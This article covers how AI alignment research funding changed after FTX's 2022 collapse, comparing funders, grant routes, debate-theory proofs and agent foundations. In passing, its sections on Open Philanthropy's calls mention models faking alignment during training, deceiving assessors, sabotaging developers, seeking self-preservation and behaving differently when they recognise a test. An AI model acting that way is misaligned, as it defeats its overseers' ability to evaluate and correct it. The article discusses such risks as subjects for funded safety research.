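# How funding for AI alignment shifted toward empirical and governance work after 2022

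## How alignment research is paid for, and the kinds of work it pays for

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than those people. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own alignment researchers. Universities and non-profit organisations employ most of the others, and a few wealthy donors have provided much of the money for that outside work. When those donors change their minds about which research is promising, lines of work start or stop.

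In November 2022, one of the newest funders of alignment research closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Since then, most new money has gone to experiments on existing AI models and to governance, while some long-running theoretical programmes have closed. Who pays for alignment research that may take ten years to matter depends partly on the kind of research and partly on how the money reaches researchers.

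### Three kinds of work

Empirical alignment research means experiments on existing AI models, such as tests of their behaviour or studies of their internal workings. Theoretical alignment research uses definitions, arguments and proofs to work out how to make AI systems safe, including ones that do not exist yet. Governance work is research and advocacy on laws, standards, company policy and international agreements for AI.

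Research on debate includes examples of the first two kinds of work. AI systems increasingly produce work that is too long or too difficult for a person to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a human judges. Several teams tested the idea empirically in 2023 and 2024 by having language models argue and counting how often a weaker judge reached the right verdict. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, read the results as some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges. Their own paper is theoretical. It proves which rules of debate guarantee that honesty wins, and contains no experiments.

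Governance funding includes a prize that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced in 2026. SFF mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, the prize offers $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security, under independent supervision, before they deploy new systems.

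### Theory that someone can check this year, and theory with no set end

Slow-payoff research is research that nobody expects to affect real AI systems for many years, and whose intermediate results outsiders find hard to judge. People often use "theoretical" to mean "slow", but only some theoretical research fits this description.

The debate paper by Li and colleagues is theoretical work that outsiders can judge. In their protocol, one AI system, Alice, defends a claim by splitting it into sub-claims and stating which are true. The other, Bob, can either object that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to individual sub-claims or choose one sub-claim, which the two then debate in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, $d$, a human judges the one small claim that remains.

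Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is sound because two-thirds of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and all sides have agreed that a majority settles the matter. If there is in fact no majority, Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, all of them among the two-thirds counted as supportive. Bob can pick one of those supportive papers at random, without knowing which are misreported, and have at least a $(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4$ chance of finding a misreported one. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let Bob win by showing that the conclusion could be overturned by a single error.

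The quantity that measures this delicacy is the fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing every answer in it reverses the conclusion. Give each block $H$ a weight $w_H \geq 0$, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim $i$ have a total weight of at most 1. Then

$$\rho = \max \sum_H w_H \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{H \ni i} w_H \leq 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

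In the two-thirds case, four separate blocks of a sixth each fit among the supportive papers, so $\rho = 4$. In the 50-of-99 case, each supportive paper is a block by itself, so $\rho = 50$. Bob's chance of following an error through $d$ rounds is at least $1/\rho^d$, so the number of repetitions needed to be almost sure of catching a lie grows roughly as $\rho^d$. With 99 sub-claims at each step and three rounds, an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 claims at the bottom level, whereas $\rho^d$ in the two-thirds case is $4^3 = 64$. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order for any protocol that can query human judgement but not look inside it.

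A specialist can check both proofs within the year, and a funder can see what the money bought. The new protocol guarantees honest answers on each question, whereas the best earlier one, from 2025, guaranteed them only on average over many questions. Because the upper and lower bounds match, anyone who wants to improve on the result knows which assumption to relax.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) is a similar theory paper. Debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and the paper shows how to use only one system. The main condition, robustness, is that the final answer must stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong. If that fraction is 1 per cent, one of the protocols has the checker examine 200 judgements at random, however many the full task involves. If more than 1 per cent are false, the sample misses all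 of them with probability at most $1/e^2$, about 14 per cent, and repeating the check reduces the risk.

Neither result is certain to be used in a real system soon. Chen and colleagues do not establish which realistic tasks are robust in their sense, and debate theory is already eight years old. Still, the field has frequently produced work that outsiders can judge, and several organizations have funded it. A grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), supports one of the debate paper's authors, and an institute of the US National Science Foundation supports another. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supported Chen and colleagues, and an Australian government department paid for *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

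Agent foundations, by contrast, is the theoretical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in any capable agent. It was long based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, much as a chess player sits outside the board. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, so it must model a world larger than itself and may need to reason about itself as a physical object in that world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) informally survey the obstacles to formalising good reasoning for such an agent. A survey like this has no final theorem, and nobody can say when the list of obstacles will be complete. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the closing part of the same series, acknowledges that basic questions were still open, such as how an imagined embedded agent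 called Emmy weighs options, models the world or solves problems.

Progress in agent foundations can be hard for a funder to recognise. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field is neither really mathematics nor really science. In the classical picture Altair sketches, a scientific theory is judged by whether it matches observations and predicts new ones, and a theorem by whether it follows from axioms, which need not reflect anything real. Neither test helps much with a proposed definition of agency, because there may be no observation yet for it to match, and a valid theorem about the wrong definition is worth very little. Altair finds it hard even to imagine which experiments would be relevant. One can object that experiments are how researchers find out whether a framework describes anything, and a grantmaker who agrees will see an unfalsifiable proposal.

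Altair does not argue strongly for funding agent foundations, either. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he writes that one more person would do more good slowing down AI than joining the field, and that he stays because of his own aptitude for theory.

### How a grant comes about

The most familiar route is the open call, or request for proposals (RFP), in which a funder lists the topics it wants and invites applications. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others ran one on safety among multiple AI systems. According to Manifund, it offered up to $300,000 for smaller awards and up to $1 million for larger ones, over one to two years. Applicants to such a call have to work on a listed topic and finish something before the money runs out, which suits experiments and well-posed theorems but is a poor fit for researchers who are still looking for the right question.

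In active grantmaking, a funder's staff seek out people and design projects instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants this way. A staff member might write the plan for a new organisation and then look for someone to found it. Staff can also back people early. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, now a large training programme for alignment researchers. A theorist whose work would never fit a request for proposals can get money this way if a staff member already thinks the problem matters and can persuade the people who approve grants.

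In regranting, a funder gives a budget to a person or body that then chooses the recipients. SFF has about 40 "speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give out quickly. An applicant needs to convince only one of them, which helps unusual work get funded. But each budget is small enough that one large salary can use up a good part of it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates money in its main rounds through a scoring procedure called the S-Process, short for "simulation process" (SFF, 2023). Evaluators called recommenders read the applications, and each draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve typically starts high and falls to zero at the point where more money would be useless. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money to entrust to each. Software then takes the recommenders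 in turn, giving the next slice of each one's money to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the software runs again. The funder can still change the result.

Because recommenders take turns rather than vote, an applicant whom one recommender badly wants to fund will usually get money, even if the others are indifferent. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $103,000 for Eisenstat Research Directions, a small theory programme, all of it from one of three panels. Neither the other two panels nor a simulated recommender, which averaged everyone's curves and had a smaller budget of its own, recommended any money. A committee that funded only what its average member liked might well have turned the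 programme down. Applicants still benefit from having a plan that strangers can follow, since at least one recommender has to put a number on the value of the first dollar.

The terms of a grant matter as much as the route the money takes. Project money pays for a stated piece of work, while general support lets an organisation or a person choose what to work on. Nearly every SFF recommendation in 2024 and 2025 was for general support, including $140,000 in 2025 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, a theory group.

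A researcher who expects no results for five years needs a funder who will trust the judgement of people close to the work, and a grant that lasts longer than that. Regranting and the S-Process can meet the first need but do badly on the second, because the recipient usually has to win funding again a year later. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the recommendation for Eisenstat's programme rose to $593,000, almost six times the previous year's figure, but the programme could not have relied on that increase to hire staff in 2024.

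General support over several years meets both needs, and it tends to come from active grantmaking by a large funder. Two such grants from Open Philanthropy went to organisations rather than individual theorists. In 2021 it gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 2025 it gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation.

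### The funders at the start of 2022

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risk from AI in 2020. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving alone gave about $409 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy was already the largest funder in the early 2020s, and most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn was second, giving mainly through SFF, which allocated $9.6 million in a single round in late 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had made small grants since 2017, typically of around $25,000 and many of them to individual researchers. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of LTFF's money in 2022, so the fund was only partly independent.

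DeepMind, OpenAI and the year-old Anthropic paid for their own safety teams, probably a few dozen people each at most, and decided what those teams worked on. Governments funded hardly any alignment research. MIRI, the main home of agent foundations, had received its largest recent gifts from outside all of these channels. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave it about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it about $4 million. The FTX Future Fund, a new funder that also had cryptocurrency money, opened in February 2022 and lasted nine months.

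## The FTX collapse and the shortage of grantmakers

The Future Fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). In June 2022, four months after opening, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of these, worth about $20 million. The fund spent more on biological risks, and still more on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

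Over 100 regrantors had their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. A three-week open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4 per cent of them. The staff also picked some grants themselves.

| Route | All grants and investments | Those in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168, about $31 million | 60, about $11 million |
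| Open call | 69, about $26 million | 15, about $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25, about $73 million | 1, about $5 million |

The fund did not separate theory from experiments, but its descriptions of individual grants allow a rough estimate. It gave $1.5 million to Cornell University for the mathematician Lionel Levine to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Another $200,000 was for a mathematician to work on agent foundations with the theorist Vanessa Kosoy for up to three years. Together these grants made up about a twelfth of the AI money. Some small grants were described only as "AI safety" research and may have paid for theory, but all the fund's grants under $50,000, in every field, came to $2 million. Even if all of that went to theory, theory received less than a fifth of the AI money, unless some larger grants also paid for it.

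People outside the fund's staff proposed both of those theory grants. Levine applied through the open call, and the staff singled out his application as one they might not otherwise have considered. A regrantor proposed the agent foundations grant. Even with this much money, the fund was already economising on its evaluators' time, and the staff liked the open call less than their other methods. It took them about twice as long as they had hoped, and they thought they could produce more than twice as much value per hour in other ways. Regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call.

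FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic, 25 times what the Future Fund had put into AI by June. That money bought shares and was separate from the fund's grants, so any total that combines the two greatly overstates what outside researchers received.

### The collapse

On 10 November 2022 the fund's five-person team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned in an open letter. They could no longer process grants. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the next morning that they were "devastated" that the fund now seemed unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy that day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

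Grantees who had already received their money worried about clawbacks, in which a bankruptcy court orders recipients to return money that a company paid out before it failed. Some researchers tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano and known mainly for theoretical work, had received $1.25 million. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside to return. It could afford to do so because it still had most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

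Individuals were more exposed. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge working on the philosophy of computer science, told Reuters that losing his FTX funding had forced him to drop out.

### Open Philanthropy's response

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, responded within days. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community while it decided how far to raise its bar for funding. If FTX's grantees came to Open Philanthropy, it would have more proposals and would have to accept a smaller share of them. Its own resources had also shrunk with the stock market, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. Open Philanthropy later reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss, which would leave them at about three-quarters of their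 peak.

The pause was partial. Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments and kept making some grants that were urgent and clearly good enough, especially small ones. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited requests for replacement money from people whose FTX money had never arrived, and from people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for creditors. Applicants had to meet the same rising standard as everyone else, although the staff promised to give some weight to continuity. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, an employee answered that it did not expect to.

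Open Philanthropy ended the pause around the end of December, once it had written new guidance for its grantmakers. It recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before, and expected to pass $700 million in 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It still had a great deal of money, so the harder problem for alignment researchers stranded by FTX's collapse was getting someone there to read their proposals.

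### One grantmaker

For technical research, that reader was Ajeya Cotra. She had been at Open Philanthropy since 2016, mostly writing long reports on questions like when transformative AI might arrive, and had never led a grant. She later told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that she had made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She could not look into any of them very deeply. The recipients were often academics, and many worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. The rescue grants thus went largely to empirical research, as most of FTX's AI money probably had.

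Cotra stayed on because the programme had no leader. Nick Beckstead had run it with two colleagues until 2021, when all three left. Beckstead went on to lead the Future Fund, and his name is first on its resignation letter. FTX had therefore drawn experienced evaluators away from Open Philanthropy before its collapse left hundreds of people looking for a new funder.

By September 2023, many people in the field thought money for AI safety was very tight. Writing for Open Philanthropy, Cotra replied that it wanted to spend more but could not evaluate all the plausible proposals. She was the only person there whose main job was to fund technical research, and she had no team. She spent the first few months entirely on applicants hit by the FTX collapse. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and considering people referred by existing advisers, and she needed the rest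 for hiring and working out which research mattered most. She had put off any open call because she could not have kept up with the applications.

Anyone who wanted to start an organisation faced a higher bar. Cotra might pay for a person's doctorate or career change but decline to fund the same person as a founder. In Open Philanthropy's experience, seed money often caused complications that academic grants did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. She was very unsure how to handle such requests, and senior staff had not had time to agree on a policy. She would have had to think each request through from scratch, which made her more reluctant to take them on.

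A month later, in Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team*, Cotra compared her programme's staffing with that of other programmes there. Eight people worked on recruiting and training newcomers to the field, five on AI governance and five on biosecurity, while her first colleague had joined only the week before. Ideally, she wrote, a team would know the most promising 5 to 30 per cent of the people in its field, hear about most plausible newcomers, seriously consider a large fraction of them, and later check what its big grants had achieved. Her team was nowhere near that. It had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and she thought more staff could easily double that amount.

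### A lack of staff, or a verdict on theory?

If Cotra's account is right, money could have moved away from theory without anyone at Open Philanthropy deciding against theory. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,000 hours a year to read proposals. An experimental proposal takes 10 hours to judge, and a theoretical one takes 40 because its value depends on whether an unfamiliar definition is the right one. She expects both kinds to be equally valuable. If 60 experimental and 10 theoretical proposals arrive, she has just enough time to read them all. If her hours fall to 500, she does the most good by reading 50 of the experimental proposals and none of the theoretical ones. Theorists then lose all their funding from her while experimenters lose only a sixth, even though her opinion of theory has not changed.

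Small grants are at a similar disadvantage. A grantmaker who gives out $25 million a year and works 2,000 hours averages $12,500 an hour. At that rate, a $200,000 grant like the one for agent foundations warrants 16 hours of attention, and a proposal that takes a full week to understand would need to be for $500,000 to warrant the time.

Some theorists are quick to assess, such as professors with long records and past grantees whose work the staff already know. A shortage of evaluators does most harm to independent researchers and would-be founders whom nobody on the staff has met, whatever they study. Experimenters in that position also lost out in 2023, but they could get noticed more easily. One of the Future Fund staff's most common complaints about their open call was that proposals were too vague, and they much preferred first drafts and prototypes to abstract descriptions. Someone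 who has run a small experiment can show a prototype, which an agent foundations researcher usually lacks.

Cotra's recruitment post gives this reading some direct support. It advertised a job for a specialist in one subfield of safety research and listed alignment theory as one of two examples, so she was at least willing to hire someone who could judge such work.

According to a footnote in the same post, however, Open Philanthropy gave considerably more to technical safety in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, with fewer people working on it. The number of evaluators therefore cannot have been the only limit on funding. The size of the team was also partly a choice. One reader asked why a funder that had granted over $300 million on AI risk had kept so few people to do it. Open Philanthropy had nearly doubled its total workforce in 2022 and added more than 30 people in 2023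 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Cotra explained in the 80,000 Hours interview that her plans were still too vague to hire for easily, and she suspected that she might have handled one batch of grants faster alone.

Open Philanthropy could also have let outsiders choose its AI safety grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) noted that it was already paying outside grantmakers to do this in global health. In AI safety, several smaller funders had evaluators but too little money. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund partly financed by Jaan Tallinn, received about 600 applications. The researcher John Wentworth reported in July 2023 that alignment grantmakers had for years lacked projects worth funding but now mostly lacked money. The Long-Term Future Fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants it had already judged worth funding. Meanwhile,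 Open Philanthropy was replacing its direct support for that fund with an offer to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, because the two organisations wanted to be more independent of each other. For individual theorists who relied on small grants, the shortage in 2023 was at least as much of money as of grantmakers.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that until 2022, most decisions on technical grants had been based on rough judgements such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She wanted to be able to explain which critical problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed and what would follow if it did. Working that out for a whole field takes months, so she kept making quick decisions of the old sort on renewals and referrals, and put her deeper effort into one subject, tests of how well AI agents carry out realistic and difficult tasks. A narrow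 request for proposals on such tests led to about $25 million in grants, and a broader companion call added $2 million to $3 million. Cotra conceded that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with far less work on each.

The list of open questions she published in October 2023 leaned the same way. It covered interpretability, models deliberately made misaligned for study, and adversarial attacks. It included assistance games, a theoretical tradition in which an AI system is uncertain about what people want, but only as a possible source of useful experiments. An independent researcher who shared MIRI's view of alignment replied that the thought of applying to the team made them feel helpless, because they did not expect its leaders to share that view. This was one person's guess, but if many theorists thought the same, the team would have struggled to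 recruit anyone able to judge theoretical work.

Although Cotra never argued that theory had failed, her standard was hard for slow theoretical work to meet, no matter how many grantmakers applied it. It gave the most weight to explaining how the work would eventually be useful, which researchers in agent foundations are often still trying to work out. Previously, a theorist with a good reputation could win a grant without that explanation.

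The shortage of staff explains why a stranger with a theoretical proposal had so little chance at Open Philanthropy in 2023, but not why tests of AI agents came first among the things one person had time to do. What the team did after it grew is better evidence of the reason. Open Philanthropy gave $40 million to technical safety research in 2024 and was on course to give more than $130 million in 2025, although it was still recruiting grantmakers (Open Philanthropy, 2025). In 2025 it also ran a large open call of the kind Cotra had put off, and most of the topics it listed were experimental.

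## Why the largest funder favoured experiments on existing models

Open Philanthropy preferred experiments well before FTX collapsed. In April 2022 it recommended $14.5 million for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, the neural networks behind today's language models (*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*). It kept that preference in its open calls of November 2023 and February 2025, and explained its reasons at length in the second.

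In the 2023 call, Cotra requested benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to measure what AI agents could do. Agents are systems that pursue an open-ended goal by using tools such as a web browser. Some experts expected them to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing tests could not settle the disagreement because most of them scored answers to self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted tests based on real professional work, with at least one task that would take a human expert a few hours or more. It wanted a high score to worry sceptics and a low score to reassure people who feared imminent catastrophe.

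The call excluded proposals to measure a model's values or whether it would refuse harmful requests, so it used safety money to fund measurements of capability. It closed in July 2024. Its grants totalled $25 million, about half of the year's spending on technical safety as reported by the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

One critic objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that at least two of the awards went to professors who were developing more capable agents. One of these awards gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for tests of agents in software engineering. Open Philanthropy had considered the danger that good benchmarks would speed up risky AI, and concluded that the early warning they could provide was worth that risk.

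### What the 2025 call asked for

Peter Favaloro, who took over technical grantmaking from Cotra in late 2024, agreed with her about the shortage of grantmakers. But when the staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The new team issued its open call partly to find out how many researchers wanted funding.

*A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) set out Open Philanthropy's plan to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing credits to a new research organisation. Projects would typically last six months to two years. New academics could ask for money to start a laboratory, and existing non-profits could ask for general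 support.

The team listed 21 research areas in five categories and marked eight as priorities. It warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar, and advised applicants who could choose between areas to avoid those three.

| Category | Aim | Areas | Priorities | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Find the situations in which a model breaks its developers' rules, and make it more reliable | 5 | 4 | 0 |
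| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Learn when models might deceive their developers or assessors | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Use a model's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Predict behaviour without having to understand a model in all its detail | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | Think more clearly about the risks, or find new ways to align superintelligent systems | 2 | 0 | 2 |

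Seven of the eight priorities were experimental. They included finding out when a model pretends to be aligned during training, and whether developers could contain AI systems that were trying to sabotage them. The eighth was to estimate how often a model will do something terrible that is too rare to turn up in testing. In its detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy called this a favourite topic for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It was still partly experimental, because the team preferred projects that checked their estimates against real models.

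Open Philanthropy prioritised no purely theoretical area. The most clearly mathematical area was the study of what training tends to produce, including why models behave well or badly in unfamiliar situations and how likely training is to yield a model that schemes against its developers. Open Philanthropy neither favoured nor discouraged this work. Applicants had to avoid relying on unrealistic assumptions and check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims.

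Open Philanthropy placed agent foundations under "conceptual clarity", one of the areas where it set a high bar for funding. It said it might support research into the nature of agency, preferably with some connection to experiments, by people with a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects. Entirely new agendas for superintelligence also faced a high bar, but the team would consider planning grants of three or six months to pay someone to write a fuller proposal and look for partners. A theorist could therefore get an unusual idea considered, but would have to make a strong case within months that its central problems were tractable.

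Proofs about debate had no obvious place among the 21 areas either. Debate came up mainly as a method to test against models that were trying to cheat. But Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its list, and a later version of the call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), allowed projects that did not study language models if their insights could plausibly transfer. The team also cautioned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and did not rank areas by importance.

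### What the call paid for

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how much it awarded through the call or how many grants it made. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel (2025) put the team's overall spending for 2025 at over $140 million. If the call cost the planned $40 million, it made up less than a third of that, although the team had money to go well beyond the plan and was still considering full proposals in September.

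The public awards went to the kinds of recipient one would expect, a non-profit laboratory and a professor. Good Ventures lists $1.1 million for the laboratory, Redwood Research, to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants, according to a university announcement reproduced by Granted AI, a grant-listing service. Two recipients are too few to show what was typical.

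The evidence on theory is indirect. Before joining the team in late 2024, Mendel had spent most of his time on what he calls "wacky theory math ideas". A fellow grantmaker, replying to his post, wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in theory and interpretability. Mendel had improved those sections of the call, which brought in better proposals. He could also evaluate such proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them to colleagues. Neither grantmaker gave a figure for theory alone or named a theoretical grant from the call, but the team was evidently making some, and hiring Mendel had raised the number. This supports the view that a shortage of people able to judge theory had been limiting grants for it.

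### The failures are already visible

In March 2025, Berger gave the central argument for experiments. Researchers had long predicted that advanced AI might try to preserve itself or exploit the limits of human supervision. Leading models had begun to provide suggestive evidence of both, so researchers could test specific predictions and try out remedies. For that reason, Berger expected the returns on technical research to keep growing. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too little on the field, partly because it was disappointed with earlier technical grants, and that it had been slow to see how better models changed the value of the work.

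Open Philanthropy largely accepted the objection that the failures of today's models may reveal little about those of far more capable ones. Most techniques that might make early systems safe depend on the AI being unable to outwit people completely, and many seemed likely to fail once it could. According to the call, trusting a superhuman system would take fundamental research towards "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave.

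The funder's team justified experiments on existing models in two ways. First, it focused on failures that would persist as models became more capable. In the priority area on accidental misbehaviour, projects had to concern models that competently pursue a forbidden goal, because the team expected mistakes and misunderstandings to become less common as models improved. Second, it proposed working in stages. If experiments make the first human-level systems reliable enough, those systems could take over much of the fundamental research.

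The second answer is weaker for research that is slow to produce results than for the rest. People can check an AI system's proof or rerun its experiment, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it had proposed the right definition of agency, so they would have to take more of that work on trust. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, by a donor who gave $25,000 to that organisation, which supports basic research, makes a related point. It argues that some of this research has a low chance of success but might be critical if AI systems prove unable to help with alignment, or if advanced AI takes longer to arrive than the donor expects. A funder can accept Berger's whole argument and still want some theory as insurance.

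### Experiments give quick feedback

Researchers who test an idea on a language model may learn within weeks that it is wrong, whereas a theorist may work from a wrong definition for years without finding out. Open Philanthropy's guide recommended answering questions about today's models with thorough experiments "wherever possible", rather than with mathematics or theorising.

Some important questions are out of reach of testing, however. Suppose that a model has a chance $p$ of causing a disaster each time someone uses it, and that testers run it $n$ times without seeing one. The probability of such a clean record is

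$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. A million clean tests are therefore still compatible with a disaster rate of nearly three in a million. If people then use the model a billion times, they could face almost 3,000 disasters. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and a capable model that recognised a test might not.

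Open Philanthropy made the same concession in general terms, which is why it prioritised estimating rare misbehaviour. The team preferred to test a method first on events common enough to find by ordinary sampling, so that researchers could compare the estimate with the true frequency. Theory of this kind still gets quick feedback. Research on embedded agency has no such intermediate check, so the argument for favouring work with quick feedback counts against it much more than against theory in general.

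### Academics can join in

Universities already employ many machine-learning researchers who know how to run experiments on models. Open Philanthropy had seen many such researchers switch to safety research and do useful work. It invited applications from people who had barely thought about safety, and the guide gave them example projects to start from. One commenter on Mendel's post used the call in teaching to get newcomers thinking about which experiments they would like to run.

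But academics bring their existing interests with them. The complaint about the benchmark grants shows the risk that a professor who wants to build better agents will accept money to test agents and carry on much as before. The 2025 call made this harder. For example, a project on containing untrustworthy AI systems needed one team to design the safeguards and another to try hard to defeat them, though the same people could serve on both. A researcher could not easily meet that condition by building a more capable agent.

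Alignment theory can recruit from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Lionel Levine's grant from the Future Fund and the recent proofs about debate show that researchers in these fields will work on alignment when given a well-posed problem. The recruitment argument therefore favours any field that can offer clear problems. Experimental work had more such problems in 2025, partly because funders and researchers had spent years preparing them.

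### Outsiders can judge the results

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for setting a high bar for research on agency. The subject had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The first reason is a judgment about the research itself, so a lack of grantmakers does not fully explain how Open Philanthropy treated agent foundations. But the team used the same words about designing more transparent kinds of language model, which is experimental work, so its wariness applied to any appealing idea that had produced few results.

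Experiments can be hard to judge too. The guide acknowledged that interpretability had suffered from a lack of agreement on how to measure progress and what counts as evidence. Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks to help settle those questions and kept funding the field in the meantime. Theorists could fairly ask for the same patience, but Open Philanthropy could reply that interpretability researchers can at least test their predictions on real models, whereas most agency research had been, in its view, "divorced from real-world AI systems".

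John Wentworth, who had reported the shortage of money in 2023, thought that this way of choosing had distorted the whole field. In December 2024 he compared alignment researchers to someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that they drift towards problems on which they can make visible progress and away from the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. Even if everyone acts in good faith, they win grants and attract students because they have results to show, and the students then take the easy problems to be the field.

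Parts of the 2025 call fit that description. Open Philanthropy admitted to favouring what its evaluators knew. It also listed criticism of existing research agendas among the topics held to a high bar, and cited Wentworth's own writing as an example. But his charge also depends on which problems are judged decisive. If the main danger is a roughly human-level system that quietly sabotages its developers, tests for sabotage are both tractable and important, and it is reasonable to favour tractable work. But if the main danger appears only in systems that can outthink every test, a decade of good experiments could miss it. Open Philanthropy named both dangers among its motivations, but most of its priorities addressed the first more directly.

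A second critic took a milder view after three conversations with the funder's staff. In a comment on Mendel's post, this person wrote that Coefficient Giving could fund work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly did not, because few of its grantmakers understood the arguments for it. The commenter added that researchers who did understand them were often poor at explaining themselves to experimenters, and that most of those who talked to the staff wanted money, which made it difficult to speak frankly. The commenter had sent the funder about ten names, many of them people who did not want to give up research for grantmaking but would have been interested in regranting. Mendel's effect on the team's theory grants suggests the diagnosis is at least partly right.

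### From open calls to active grantmaking

Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls, pitching ideas to researchers and persuading applicants to be more ambitious. In 2026 Coefficient Giving moved further towards active grantmaking. It stopped taking applications to its open governance call on 25 January so that its staff could spend more time identifying and filling critical gaps themselves, according to the closing notice on *Request for Proposals*. The technical call had simply reached its deadline in April 2025, with a grace period until July.

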